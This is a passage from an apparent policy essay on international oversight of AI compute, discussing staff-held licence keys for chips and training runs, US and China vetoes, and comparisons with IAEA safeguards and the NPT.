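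Some proposals give staff a little of this power. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a run that went over the limits without approval would have to halt and could resume only if the staff agreed. The staff could also exempt safe categories of work, such as medical technology. The United States and China would keep a veto over these decisions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the machines in a chip factory could be set to make a different design only if a representative of an international body authorised it. A government might accept such a key because it protects everybody against a rival's secret changes and cannot stop a laboratory that is already working.

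States could give the staff more authority as they came to trust them. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its inspections became far more intrusive over the following decades. An AI agency could begin by licensing chips in countries that have no hope of becoming approvers. These countries might welcome a key held by staff, since the likely alternative is one held by Washington or Beijing. The two largest powers would meanwhile keep a veto over each other's runs. This would be unequal in much the same way as the NPT, which imposes full inspections only on states without nuclear weapons, and other governments would resent the inequality.

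If even that proved impossible, the staff could still sign public reports on each application while the states kept every licence key. The reports would make it harder for a government to claim it had not known a run was dangerous. But they would not keep chips running if the states deadlocked, or stop a majority from shutting out one country by refusing to sign its licences.
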